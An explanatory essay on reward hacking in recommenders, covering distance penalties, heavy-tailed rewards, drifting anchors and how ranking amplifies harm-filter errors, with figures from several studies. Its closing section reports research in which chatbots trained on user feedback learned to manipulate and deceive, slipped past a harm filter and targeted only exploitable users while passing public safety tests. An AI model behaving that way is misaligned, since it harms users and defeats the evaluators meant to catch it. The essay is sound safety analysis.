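KL divergence can stay small even when a new policy makes a very rare recommendation far more common. If the new policy raises one item from one recommendation in a million to one in a hundred, and reduces everything else in proportion, the divergence is about 0.08, close to the 0.06 for the cautious β = 2 policy in the invented feed. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about 100.

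A fault in the reward model can make such an item attractive. Suppose the invented feed also contains a glitched video, which the base policy shows once in a million recommendations and whose predicted reward is far too high. With a KL penalty at β = 2, the video gets 1.2% of the feed if its predicted reward is 20, 13% if it is 25 and 65% if it is 30. A chi-squared penalty of (β/2)·χ² matches the KL penalty for small changes. With that penalty, the video would get only about 15 recommendations in a million, even if its predicted reward were 30.

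*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M, however high, and any KL budget ε, however small, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε. Rewards are heavy-tailed when the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx).

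The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t. Since these rewards all exceed t, they add roughly c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the base policy's chance of a reward above t. If the reward distribution under the base policy has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

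For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, which makes the base policy's average 1.5. Each change in this table doubles that average to about 3:

| Rewards made more common | Share under base policy | New share | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
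| Above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1 million |

The more extreme the rewards, the smaller the change in policy as measured by KL divergence and the larger as measured by chi-squared divergence. A step in the proofs of Laidlaw and colleagues explains why limiting chi-squared divergence still works. It shows that the average proxy reward cannot rise by more than √χ² times the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. But if the tail is as heavy as 1/x², the standard deviation is infinite, so this bound gives no protection either.

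If true value is light-tailed, a small KL divergence from the base policy keeps average true value close to the base policy's. "Catastrophic Goodhart", as Kwa and colleagues use the term, therefore means an enormous proxy reward with no more true value than before, which does not meet the definition of reward hacking used here. The outcome could be much worse if the harm is heavy-tailed as well, because the theorem's construction would then lower true value by any chosen amount with almost no increase in KL divergence.

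The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase reward and divergence together. Strictly speaking, no recommender's scores have a heavy tail, because a finite catalogue has a highest score, but they may follow one up to that maximum. A weighted sum of predicted probabilities can never exceed the sum of its positive weights. Scores built from revenue or counts of later reshares have no such limit, and a few Facebook posts had scores as high as a billion.

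Rankers that keep every item above a cut-off can also fail. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the cut-off rises, the items above it are eventually worth no more on average than items picked at random. If the errors have very light tails and true value has no upper bound, raising the cut-off increases the average true value of the selected items without limit. This second result also requires independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice. The invented feed has no extreme scores, but its errors are largest on its worst items, and the ranker still hacks its reward.

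Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two chatbot reward models. The distributions were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 and the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not test a recommender, but an operator could run the heavy-tail check on its own logged scores in an afternoon.

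Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. If the invented feed capped predicted rewards at 3, the glitched video would get two or three recommendations in a million at β = 2. But the cap also removes real differences between rewards above it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that, with its profits clipped, would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

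### Small changes that build up in users

The later drift that Xiao and Wang warn about can be large even when each recommendation stays close to the old policy. Suppose that one kind of video permanently tips a viewer into compulsive scrolling. The old policy shows such a video once in 1,000 recommendations and the new one once in 100. The KL divergence is about 0.014 per recommendation. After 100 recommendations, 63% of viewers are scrolling compulsively, compared with 10% under the old policy.

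The occupancy measure captures this difference. It records how often a policy leads to each combination of user state s and recommendation a over time:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (sum over t of γᵗ · P(state s and recommendation a at step t))

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. A policy's average reward is the reward of each combination weighted by μ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true value, whatever the true reward is.

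Penalties on individual recommendations offer no such assurance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for a whole family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and for any fixed way of scaling the penalty. In each case they construct an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward. In their construction, which resembles the scrolling example, the new policy doubles a small chance of entering a permanent state that scores well on the proxy but is bad. An operator could sum the divergence over a session instead of averaging it (the sum is 0.89 in the scrolling example), but would then need to know how long such effects last to set the penalty correctly.

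A penalty on the occupancy measure does come with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy reward and true value under the base policy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of true value and proxy reward. Then

(gain in true value)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The new policy must never enter a combination of state and recommendation that the base policy never reaches. If the right-hand side is above zero, true value has risen. This leads to the objective

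maximise J(π, R̃) − λ·√χ², with λ = σ̃·√(1 − r²)

so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

Users in the invented feed never change, so its occupancy measure is each kind of item's share of the feed. With the penalty (β/2)·χ², true value peaks at 0.90 when β is about 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the best KL penalty. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.12 at this peak, and the actual gain is 0.24. Choosing β badly is also less risky with the chi-squared penalty, because reward hacking starts only when β falls below about 0.37, compared with 1.35 for KL. As with clipping, the chi-squared penalty does well here partly because harmful items start out rare.

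To use the theorem, an operator has to know r, which requires measuring true value under the base policy. A survey that asks users whether particular recommendations were worth their time could provide this measurement. Random noise in the answers would tend to lower the measured r and so strengthen the penalty, which is the safer error. But a survey that shared the proxy's biases would raise the measured r and weaken the penalty.

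The guarantee can also be useless. For every value of r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy is better than the old one on both measures, but no policy brings the bound above zero. The operator then avoids reward hacking by keeping the old policy.

They tested the idea in five environments, each with a known true reward that training did not use:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is a short commute. The hacking policy parks a car on the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone behind the parked car waits indefinitely.
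- A controller gives insulin to simulated diabetic patients. The proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
- A policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that leaves out political costs.
- A chatbot trains against a small reward model, while a much larger one stands in for the truth.
- A robot in a small grid waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

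The base policies included an imitation of human driving, an imitation of a standard insulin controller and a blend of strategies that governments used against COVID-19. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
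| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The insulin results are the strongest evidence for using occupancy measures. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. In this setting, penalising differences in actions brought no improvement over the base policy, while penalising differences in occupancy closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. The chatbot makes only one decision per conversation, so the two penalties are identical and the improvement comes entirely from using chi-squared divergence.

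The other results are more mixed. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalty recovered only a small part of the possible gain. In the traffic simulator, a penalty that tracked states but not actions scored −2.18, well below the simple penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method's result at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a real operator cannot see. However, they found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which matters more in practice than the best score.

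None of the five environments is a recommender, and estimating occupancy on a platform would be far harder. The method repeatedly gathers fresh histories from both the new policy and the old one. It trains a network to tell the two sets apart, uses the network's output to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation, and reduces the reward in situations that have become much more common. Running the old policy is easy in a simulator, but a platform would have to keep a group of real users on it for as long as the effects take to appear, which could be months. Those users and the users on the new policy would need the same catalogue over the same period, or the network could tell their histories apart by date.

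Old logs are a poor substitute for sessions from the new policy, because the variance of reweighted estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Xiao and Wang note. In the scrolling example, the average squared weight grows by about 8% with each recommendation as long as the policies keep differing by that much. After 100 recommendations, a million logged sessions would be about as informative as 400 sessions from the new policy.

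An easier option is to compare summaries, such as session length, hours of use and the mix of topics, between the main population and a small group on the old policy. Summarising detailed states can only reduce the measured divergence, so the operator would underestimate the drift. But session length alone would probably have exposed the compulsive scrolling.

### An old policy that was already bad

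Suppose a company trained its current recommender on engagement for years and now adopts it as the base policy. In the invented feed, that might mean starting from the β = 0.5 policy, which shows 21% harmful items and has a true value of −0.39. A perfect penalty would keep the true value at −0.39. The correlation between proxy reward and true value is now negative, so the same proxy no longer qualifies as reasonable, and even a tiny step towards it lowers the true value.

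Staying close to the log also favours whatever was already popular. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at Kuaishou, studied this problem in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*. They looked at methods that learn from logs and deliberately avoid choices the logs support poorly. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer. In a recommender, popular categories take an ever larger share of recommendations.

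MOPO, the method they examined most closely, trains the recommender on simulated users and lowers each predicted reward by a penalty that grows with the prediction's uncertainty. Predictions are most uncertain for items that rarely appear in the log, so the penalty is largest for unpopular items, even those people would enjoy. On KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users rated or watched almost all of 3,327 videos, a heavier penalty increased both the reward per recommendation and the share of videos from the dominant categories.

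They also looked for signs that this matters to users, in KuaiRand and in the logs of 120,322 listeners on the music service Last.fm. They measured repetition by dividing each user's daily views by the number of different categories or artists viewed that day. In nearly every group of similarly active users, people with more repetitive days were less likely to return the next day. Repetition may not be the cause, since someone losing interest in an app might also browse it more narrowly, but the pattern appears on two quite different services.

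Their remedy, DORL, adds a second term to the reward that is higher in situations where the old system recommended many different items. To estimate this term, they search all users' logs for the same recent items, in any order, and measure how varied the next recommendations were. The term depends on the user's situation and not on the recommended item, so it works indirectly, by leading the policy towards situations where the logged recommendations are more varied.

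| Method on KuaiRec | Total reward | Reward per video | Videos per session | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.0 | 0.770 | 15.6 | 36.2% |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 0.892 | 12.8 | 47.9% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 37.9% |

The gain in total reward is large, but Gao and colleagues designed the simulated users' behaviour themselves. A session ended when a category recurred within a few recommendations, or after 30 videos. A method that promotes variety should do well with such users. With simulated users based on KuaiRand, DORL's total was 11.9 and the other two methods scored 10.9, a gap no larger than the variation in the results.

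Variety also doesn't guarantee quality. If the old system showed a wide range of infuriating posts, DORL would steer towards them. Encouraging variety also conflicts with the advice on extreme scores, because the rare items that a chi-squared penalty holds back include new creators and minority interests as well as glitches and harmful posts. An operator who wants protection from the bad items has to accept slower discovery of the good ones or find another way to tell them apart.

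The more direct remedy is to choose a better base policy. A team could imitate only the logged sessions that users later rated as worthwhile, or start from a simple feed of posts from accounts people follow. Either would probably score lower on the proxy at first, which makes it hard to justify inside a company that measures success by the proxy.

### An anchor that moves with each update

Engineers retrain recommenders constantly, and the convenient choice of base policy is the model currently in use. Small steps can then add up, as they do with clipped updates, and the solution to the KL-penalised objective shows by how much. The first update gives

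π₁(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(R̃(a)/β)

The second starts from π₁ and multiplies by the same factor again:

π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a)·exp(R̃(a)/β) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(2R̃(a)/β)

After k updates, each penalised for moving away from the previous policy, the exponent is kR̃(a)/β. A single update from π₀ with a penalty of β/k would produce the same policy. If the reward stays the same and each update reaches its optimum, no value of β prevents the drift in the long run.

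In the invented feed with β = 1, the second update lands on the −0.39 of the β = 0.5 policy, and later ones go much further:

| Update | KL from previous policy | KL from original policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.89 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.96 | 2.35 | −2.18 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 3.26 | 2.73 | −3.80 |

An engineer who monitors only the distance from the previous model sees four small updates of about the same size. By monitoring the distance from the original policy, the engineer would have noticed the problem by the second or third update. A year of weekly updates at β = 1 is equivalent to one update at β = 0.02. For the year's updates to be equivalent to one update at the feed's best β, about 2.6, each would need β = 135, which would make any single week's change almost undetectable.

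Keeping the original policy as a fixed anchor stops this accumulation, but it also penalises the recommender for adapting to changes in the news or in users' interests, even when those interests changed for reasons unrelated to the recommender. The problem is worse for new items, because the old policy gave them a probability of zero and showing them at all makes the divergence infinite. For a news feed, an anchor defined over particular items would be useless within days.

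Freezing the old model instead of its list of probabilities partly solves this problem, because the model can still score a new video from its description, length and creator. An operator can also anchor only the mix of broad categories and leave the choice within each category free, but the policy could then drift towards the worst items in a permitted category.

A compromise is to split the penalty, with a fraction w for distance from the original policy and the rest for distance from the latest one. Each update then gives

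πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ π₀(a)ʷ · πₖ(a)¹⁻ʷ · exp(R̃(a)/β)

If the exponent on the reward is n/β after one update, it is ((1 − w)·n + 1)/β after the next. n converges to 1/w, so total drift never exceeds that of a single update with β·w in place of β. With w = 0.1 and β = 26, the policy would approach the best feed available under a KL penalty and stay there however many times it is retrained.

The operator will still have to replace the original anchor eventually. The sensible time is after a measure other than the proxy, such as a survey, shows that the newer policy serves users at least as well. If the operator re-anchors on a schedule, or whenever engagement rises, the derivation applies again with larger steps.

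### Uncertainty in a learned base policy

When no copy of the trusted policy exists, for example because human editors made the choices, engineers can train a model to imitate those choices and penalise the recommender for departing from that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty can fail to control a capable system if the imitation is Bayesian, meaning it weighs many possible explanations of what it has observed.

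The problem starts with the imitation policy's uncertainty about situations that rarely appear in the log. Suppose editors never choose a harmful video, and we estimate the chance that they would by adding one imaginary choice of each kind, harmful and harmless, to each situation. The estimate is 1 in 10,002 for a situation that appears 10,000 times, but 1 in 10 for one that appears only eight times. A policy that always shows the harmful video therefore has a KL divergence from the imitation of 9.2 in the familiar situation and only 2.3 in the unfamiliar one, even though the editors would have refused in both.

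The Bayesian version makes the gap wider. The imitator averages over many candidate models of the trusted policy, each weighted by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted the log. One candidate might match the editors in every logged situation but show only outrage once a session runs longer than any in the log, so the log provides no evidence against it. If this candidate has a weight of 1 in 1,000, the average gives any sequence of choices at least a thousandth of the probability that the candidate gives it. A new policy can therefore copy the candidate indefinitely with a total penalty of at most log 1,000, or about 6.9. Over 1,000 recommendations, this is less than 0.007 each.

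A stricter measure of distance doesn't remove the loophole. An earlier version of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), measures how much evidence an onlooker would expect to gain that the new policy, and not the base policy, had chosen the actions. It constrains the worst case of this measure over everything the system might observe. The ceiling of 6.9 still applies in that worst case because it holds however the user responds. A system that plans ahead also has a reason to bring about unfamiliar situations, because the penalty is weakest there.

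It is uncertain how much this matters for today's feeds. Most recommenders use an ordinary neural network to imitate the old policy, and such a network does not keep an explicit list of candidates. A system that optimises one session at a time also has limited ability to steer users into situations unlike its training data. But ordinary neural networks give unreliable probabilities in those situations too, so the basic worry still applies.

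Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", an alternative they describe as theoretical. The base policy would treat an action as unlikely whenever the trusted policy plausibly might not take it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) provides related theory for an imitator that keeps unlikely events unlikely in an environment that never resets. A recommender team could approximate the idea by training several imitators and giving each item the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. In an unfamiliar situation the imitators would disagree, so these lowest probabilities would add up to well under 1, and the system could fill the remaining slots from a simpler feed that the operator trusts.

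This caution has the drawback that Gao and colleagues measured. The imitators' predictions differ most for items that rarely appear in the log, so a rule that relies only on predictions they share would again favour items that were already popular. If the trusted policy was software, the operator can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy and computing its probabilities directly.

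## How ranking magnifies the errors of a harm filter

A distance penalty slows the rise of every rare item, good or bad, so it makes sense to add a harm filter that targets the bad ones. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement, for example, hides posts that score above a threshold, according to *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022). Theoretical work on recommenders sometimes sets filter errors aside. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) assumes "perfect filtering" to study harmful content that users find off the platform. Real filters miss some harmful items, and the ranker then sorts these with everything else that passed.

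*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this combination in language models. A chatbot can generate several answers, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

They did not test a recommender. Their results probably carry over in broad terms to feeds, which also filter and then rank, but this is an inference. An important weakness is that their theory assumes the candidates are independent draws from one distribution, which a feed's candidates are not.

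### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking has two stages, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of harmful items among the candidates that pass the filter. Amplification is how much the ranker raises those items' chance of selection.

Suppose 0.5% of the candidates reaching the ranker are harmful items that the filter missed. Picking one candidate at random would show a harmful item 0.5% of the time. But if the ranker places missed items above every safe one, a harmful item comes first whenever the pool contains one. If each candidate independently has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a pool of 500 contains at least one harmful item with probability 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

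| Candidates in the pool | Missed harmful items expected | Chance that one comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | 99.9% |

Pools of this size are realistic. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's 2023 system gathered roughly 1,500 candidates for each request before a simple model narrowed them down for the main ranker.

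The filter is equally accurate in every row. If the ranker instead placed the harmful items the filter missed below all safe ones, a harmful item would almost never come first with the same filter and a pool of 500. An operator therefore can't judge a feed's safety from the filter's average accuracy alone.

Operators can also check posts after ranking. X removes spam and violent or graphic posts from the selected list in a final check, according to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*. A late check has few posts to examine, so it can use a slower, more accurate model. If it caught 90% of the harmful posts the first filter missed, the 92% in the example would fall to 22%. This assumes the two filters' errors are unrelated, but classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same posts.

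### How the odds depend on the highest scores

Missed items rarely outrank everything, so Wachi and colleagues derive bounds for the general case. For any score t, let a be the probability that a random candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the probability that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. With N independent candidates, the chance of safety hacking is

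- at least (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ
- at most 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ + (1 − a − b)ᴺ

An unsafe candidate must win if at least one unsafe candidate and no safe one scores above t, so the probability of this event is the lower bound. The upper bound is 1 minus the probability that at least one safe candidate and no unsafe one scores above t, since a safe candidate then wins. Both bounds hold for every t, so one can search for the value that makes each tightest.

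If b is 0.5% and a is 0.05%, a pool of 500 candidates contains on average 2.5 unsafe candidates and 0.25 safe ones above t. Under the bounds, the chance of safety hacking is between 72% and 98%.

As the pool grows, safe candidates eventually score above any fixed t that they can reach, so t has to rise with the pool size. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if t can be chosen for each pool size N so that N·a shrinks to zero while N·b grows without limit. This condition means that nearly every candidate above a high enough score is a missed harmful one.

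Errors in the reward model can produce this condition. If true rewards lie within a finite range, and the model's overestimates have roughly normal tails with a wider spread for harmful items the filter missed than for safe items, the condition holds however much lower the harmful items' true rewards are.

Wachi and colleagues also construct a case in which the filter and the ranker both look nearly perfect. A share ε of candidates is unsafe but passes the filter, and the ranker scores these slightly above the rest. Both models' root-mean-square errors shrink in proportion to √ε. Yet when the ranker chooses from a pool of about 3/ε candidates, it still picks an unsafe one 95% of the time.

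If ε is one in 10,000, this takes about 30,000 candidates. With a pool of 500, the chance is only about 5%. A better filter therefore protects as long as the pool stays the same size, but engineers can undo that protection by enlarging the pool to improve recommendations.

Larger pools can also reduce quality when safety is not at issue. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the top-scoring answer from N independent samples falls short of a good policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part is proportional to √N times the reward model's typical error, so quadrupling the pool doubles that part.

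*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) found that rerankers improved search results at first as they scored more documents, then gradually became less effective. This suggests that the problem also occurs when candidates come from a retrieval system instead of independent sampling, although the study concerned search quality, not harm.

### Why a feed's odds differ

Harmful posts often come in groups, for example from one creator or with the same coded wording. If the posts the filter missed always came in groups of five, a pool of 500 would still contain 2.5 of them on average, but the chance that it contained any would fall from 92% to about 39%. When a pool did contain a group, those posts could take the first five places in the ranking.

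Contamination also differs between users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports a large experiment on online behaviour, found that some users' past engagement had led their feeds to show them many toxic posts. If all the contamination in the example fell on a tenth of users, 5% of the items in their pools would be harmful, and a harmful item would almost always rank first. Other users would see no harmful items, so the average chance of one ranking first would be only about 10%, despite near-certain failure for the exposed tenth. Similarly, Wachi and colleagues show that if the tail condition holds for a given share of prompts, the average chance of safety hacking eventually reaches at least that share.

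Candidate retrieval can make contamination worse before ranking begins. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) shows that interactions between retrieval models and the ranker significantly affect a recommender's performance. A retrieval model that selects posts for likely engagement may pick out harmful items that the filter missed, for the same reasons the ranker does. Wachi and colleagues suspect that searches guided by scores amplify filter errors more than independent sampling does, but their results do not establish this.

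Harmful posts that pass a filter may also attract unusual engagement, but this has to be measured. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg observed that engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what a platform allows, even when people later say they dislike it. If the same pattern holds around a filter's threshold, the harmful posts that narrowly pass will be among the most engaging candidates.

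Li and Gao's evidence is more mixed. Posts linking to low-credibility sources drew a larger share of their engagement from quick reactions such as likes, but did not necessarily receive more engagement overall. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. If a ranker adds up all predicted reactions, likes can offset a shortage of replies.

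In Li and Gao's simulation of X's ranker, changing the weights on these reactions barely reduced the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. A rule that lowered a post's score unless the system predicted enough replies and quotes reduced that advantage much more, with no loss of engagement. The result depends on simulated users, and replies can be angry, as Facebook found when it rewarded comments. Still, it suggests that how a score combines reactions affects which posts reach the top.

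### Experiments with language models

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a toy problem. The filter correctly rejected 60% of the candidate answers and passed the rest, which were safe answers (39% of all candidates) and unsafe ones (1%). Safe answers were worth 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones that passed.

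Choosing the highest-scoring answer returned an unsafe one 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the answers that passed the filter kept the unsafe share near 2.5% for every pool size, so the filter's errors alone did not cause the increase. When the errors had the same spread for safe and unsafe answers, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 candidates, which shows that ranking can also remove a filter's errors.

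The main experiment used 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, the researchers generated 256 answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, judged which answers were unsafe. They then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and separately replaced Llama Guard with Google's ShieldGemma.

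An unsafe answer can win because no safe answer passed the filter or because it outscored the safe ones that did. The table separates these cases and leaves out trials in which the filter rejected everything:

| Filter and ranker | Answers per prompt | Unsafe answer returned | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
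| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With more answers to choose from, the system nearly always had a safe one available, but it returned unsafe answers more often when it used Beaver. Beaver's scores for the chosen answers rose, but GPT-5 mini's ratings of their safety and usefulness fell.

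Skywork reversed the trend on the same answers and filter decisions, so the difference of 6.6 percentage points at 256 answers comes entirely from ranking. This is the best evidence in the study that a filter's accuracy doesn't determine the outcome.

The increases are much smaller than in the toy problem. The rise with ShieldGemma was 2.7 points, with standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 points on the two figures, so it is weak evidence by itself. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and a strong ranker could select answers that exploit those mistakes too. The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur with real models, but 13.4% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a recommender's feed.

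### Combining a filter with a distance penalty

The filter reduces the share of harmful items before ranking, and a distance penalty limits how much the ranker can multiply that share. To measure the combined effect, take the base policy, remove the items that the filter rejects, and scale up the rest. Let κ be the harmful share under this filtered base policy, and let χ² be the new policy's chi-squared divergence from it. Wachi and colleagues prove that

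harmful share under the new policy ≤ κ + √(χ²·κ·(1 − κ))

This limit does not depend on the size of the pool. By this measure, choosing the top-scoring item from 500 candidates offers little protection. It can multiply an item's probability by up to 500, which allows a χ² of up to 499. With κ at 0.5%, the bound would then exceed 100%. To guarantee a harmful share of at most 5%, an operator would have to keep χ² below about 0.41.

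In the invented feed, a filter that catches 90% of harmful items reduces their share under the base policy from 1% to about 0.1%. Adding the KL penalty gives these results:

| β | True value without filter | True value with filter | Harmful share without filter | Harmful share with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base policy) | 0.655 | 0.71 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
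| 1 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | 0.66 | 20.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | −3.80 | −1.02 | 77.6% | 25.7% |
| Near zero | −5 | −5 | 100% | 100% |

Without a penalty, the filter makes no difference in the end, because the optimiser promotes the harmful items that remain. At β = 0.5, the filter raises true value from −0.39 to 0.66. This only just avoids reward hacking, and it is worse than the 0.71 the operator would get by filtering the base policy without optimising. Even a perfect filter would raise true value only to 0.81, because almost a third of the feed would still be outrage.

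At β = 0.5, the harmful share is 2.5%, still 25 times as large as under the filtered base policy. The chi-squared divergence is about 1.47, which gives an upper bound of about 3.9% on the harmful share.

Repeated updates can undo the filter's benefit. If each update at β = 1 uses the previous policy as its base, it multiplies the ratio of harmful to good items by about 4.5. Two updates multiply it by about 20, which more than cancels the filter's tenfold reduction.

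Wachi and colleagues adapt a method from Huang and colleagues that penalises chi-squared divergence directly. The method, constrained pessimistic sampling, first caps extreme rewards. It then gives no weight to items that score below a cut-off and weights the rest in proportion to how far they score above it. A KL penalty uses exponential weights instead. In the invented feed, a penalty of (β/2)·χ² with β at 0.5 keeps the harmful share below 0.5% and raises true value to about 1.01. In the toy problem, with β at 1, the rate of unsafe answers stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every pool size, but with β at 0.02 it reached 15% at 8,192 candidates.

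Wachi and colleagues caution that regularised selection is not always safer. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at 256 candidates, compared with 6.8% for choosing the highest-scoring answer. When a ranker tends to put safe items first, a penalty that limits its influence also lets through some unsafe items that it would otherwise have ranked too low to be selected. The operator can't tell whether regularisation will make selection safer without checking how the ranker scores the harmful items that the filter misses.

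To use the bound, the operator also has to measure κ independently of the filter. In a randomised trial with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, Grüning and Katsaros hid newsfeed posts that scored at least 0.70 on an automated toxicity scale, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. They appear to have used the same scale to decide which posts were offensive. If so, the 95% figure shows that the filter hid most of what it flagged, but excludes offensive posts that scored below 0.70.

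People would need to review a random sample of the items that passed, including items no user has reported. A small sample reveals little when contamination is rare. If κ is 0.1%, reviewers who check 1,000 items have about a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones.

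## Independent audits of a running system

Reviewers carry out a small audit when they check a random sample of what a harm filter let through. The findings of an independent audit do not feed into the training reward, so they give the operator a measurement that nobody has trained the recommender to improve.

In the invented feed, an auditor who asked users how much they valued their recommendations would see true value collapse while the proxy reward rose. The operator could also use the answers to help set the penalty for distance from the base policy.

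### Training on the audit

An audit score becomes less informative once a company optimises for it. Suppose an auditor reports the share of harmful items in the invented feed each month, and the company trains its recommender to keep that share at 1%. The audit then works as a harm floor, and the company passes every month even though the other 99% of the feed is outrage.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a similar problem in chatbots. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who sometimes approved of answers that were bad for them. Within a few rounds, the models learned to manipulate or deceive. The researchers then used a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings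 but backfired in others, where the chatbot moved to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

They also mixed ordinary safety data into the training. The chatbots then did better on public tests for toxicity and flattery, but their harmful behaviour barely fell. Anyone relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on the public tests were the same as before. Williams and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to examine conversations like those in the training data, which outsiders normally cannot obtain. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. But recommenders also learn from user feedback, and they usually have a long record of each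 user's behaviour that they could use to tell people apart.

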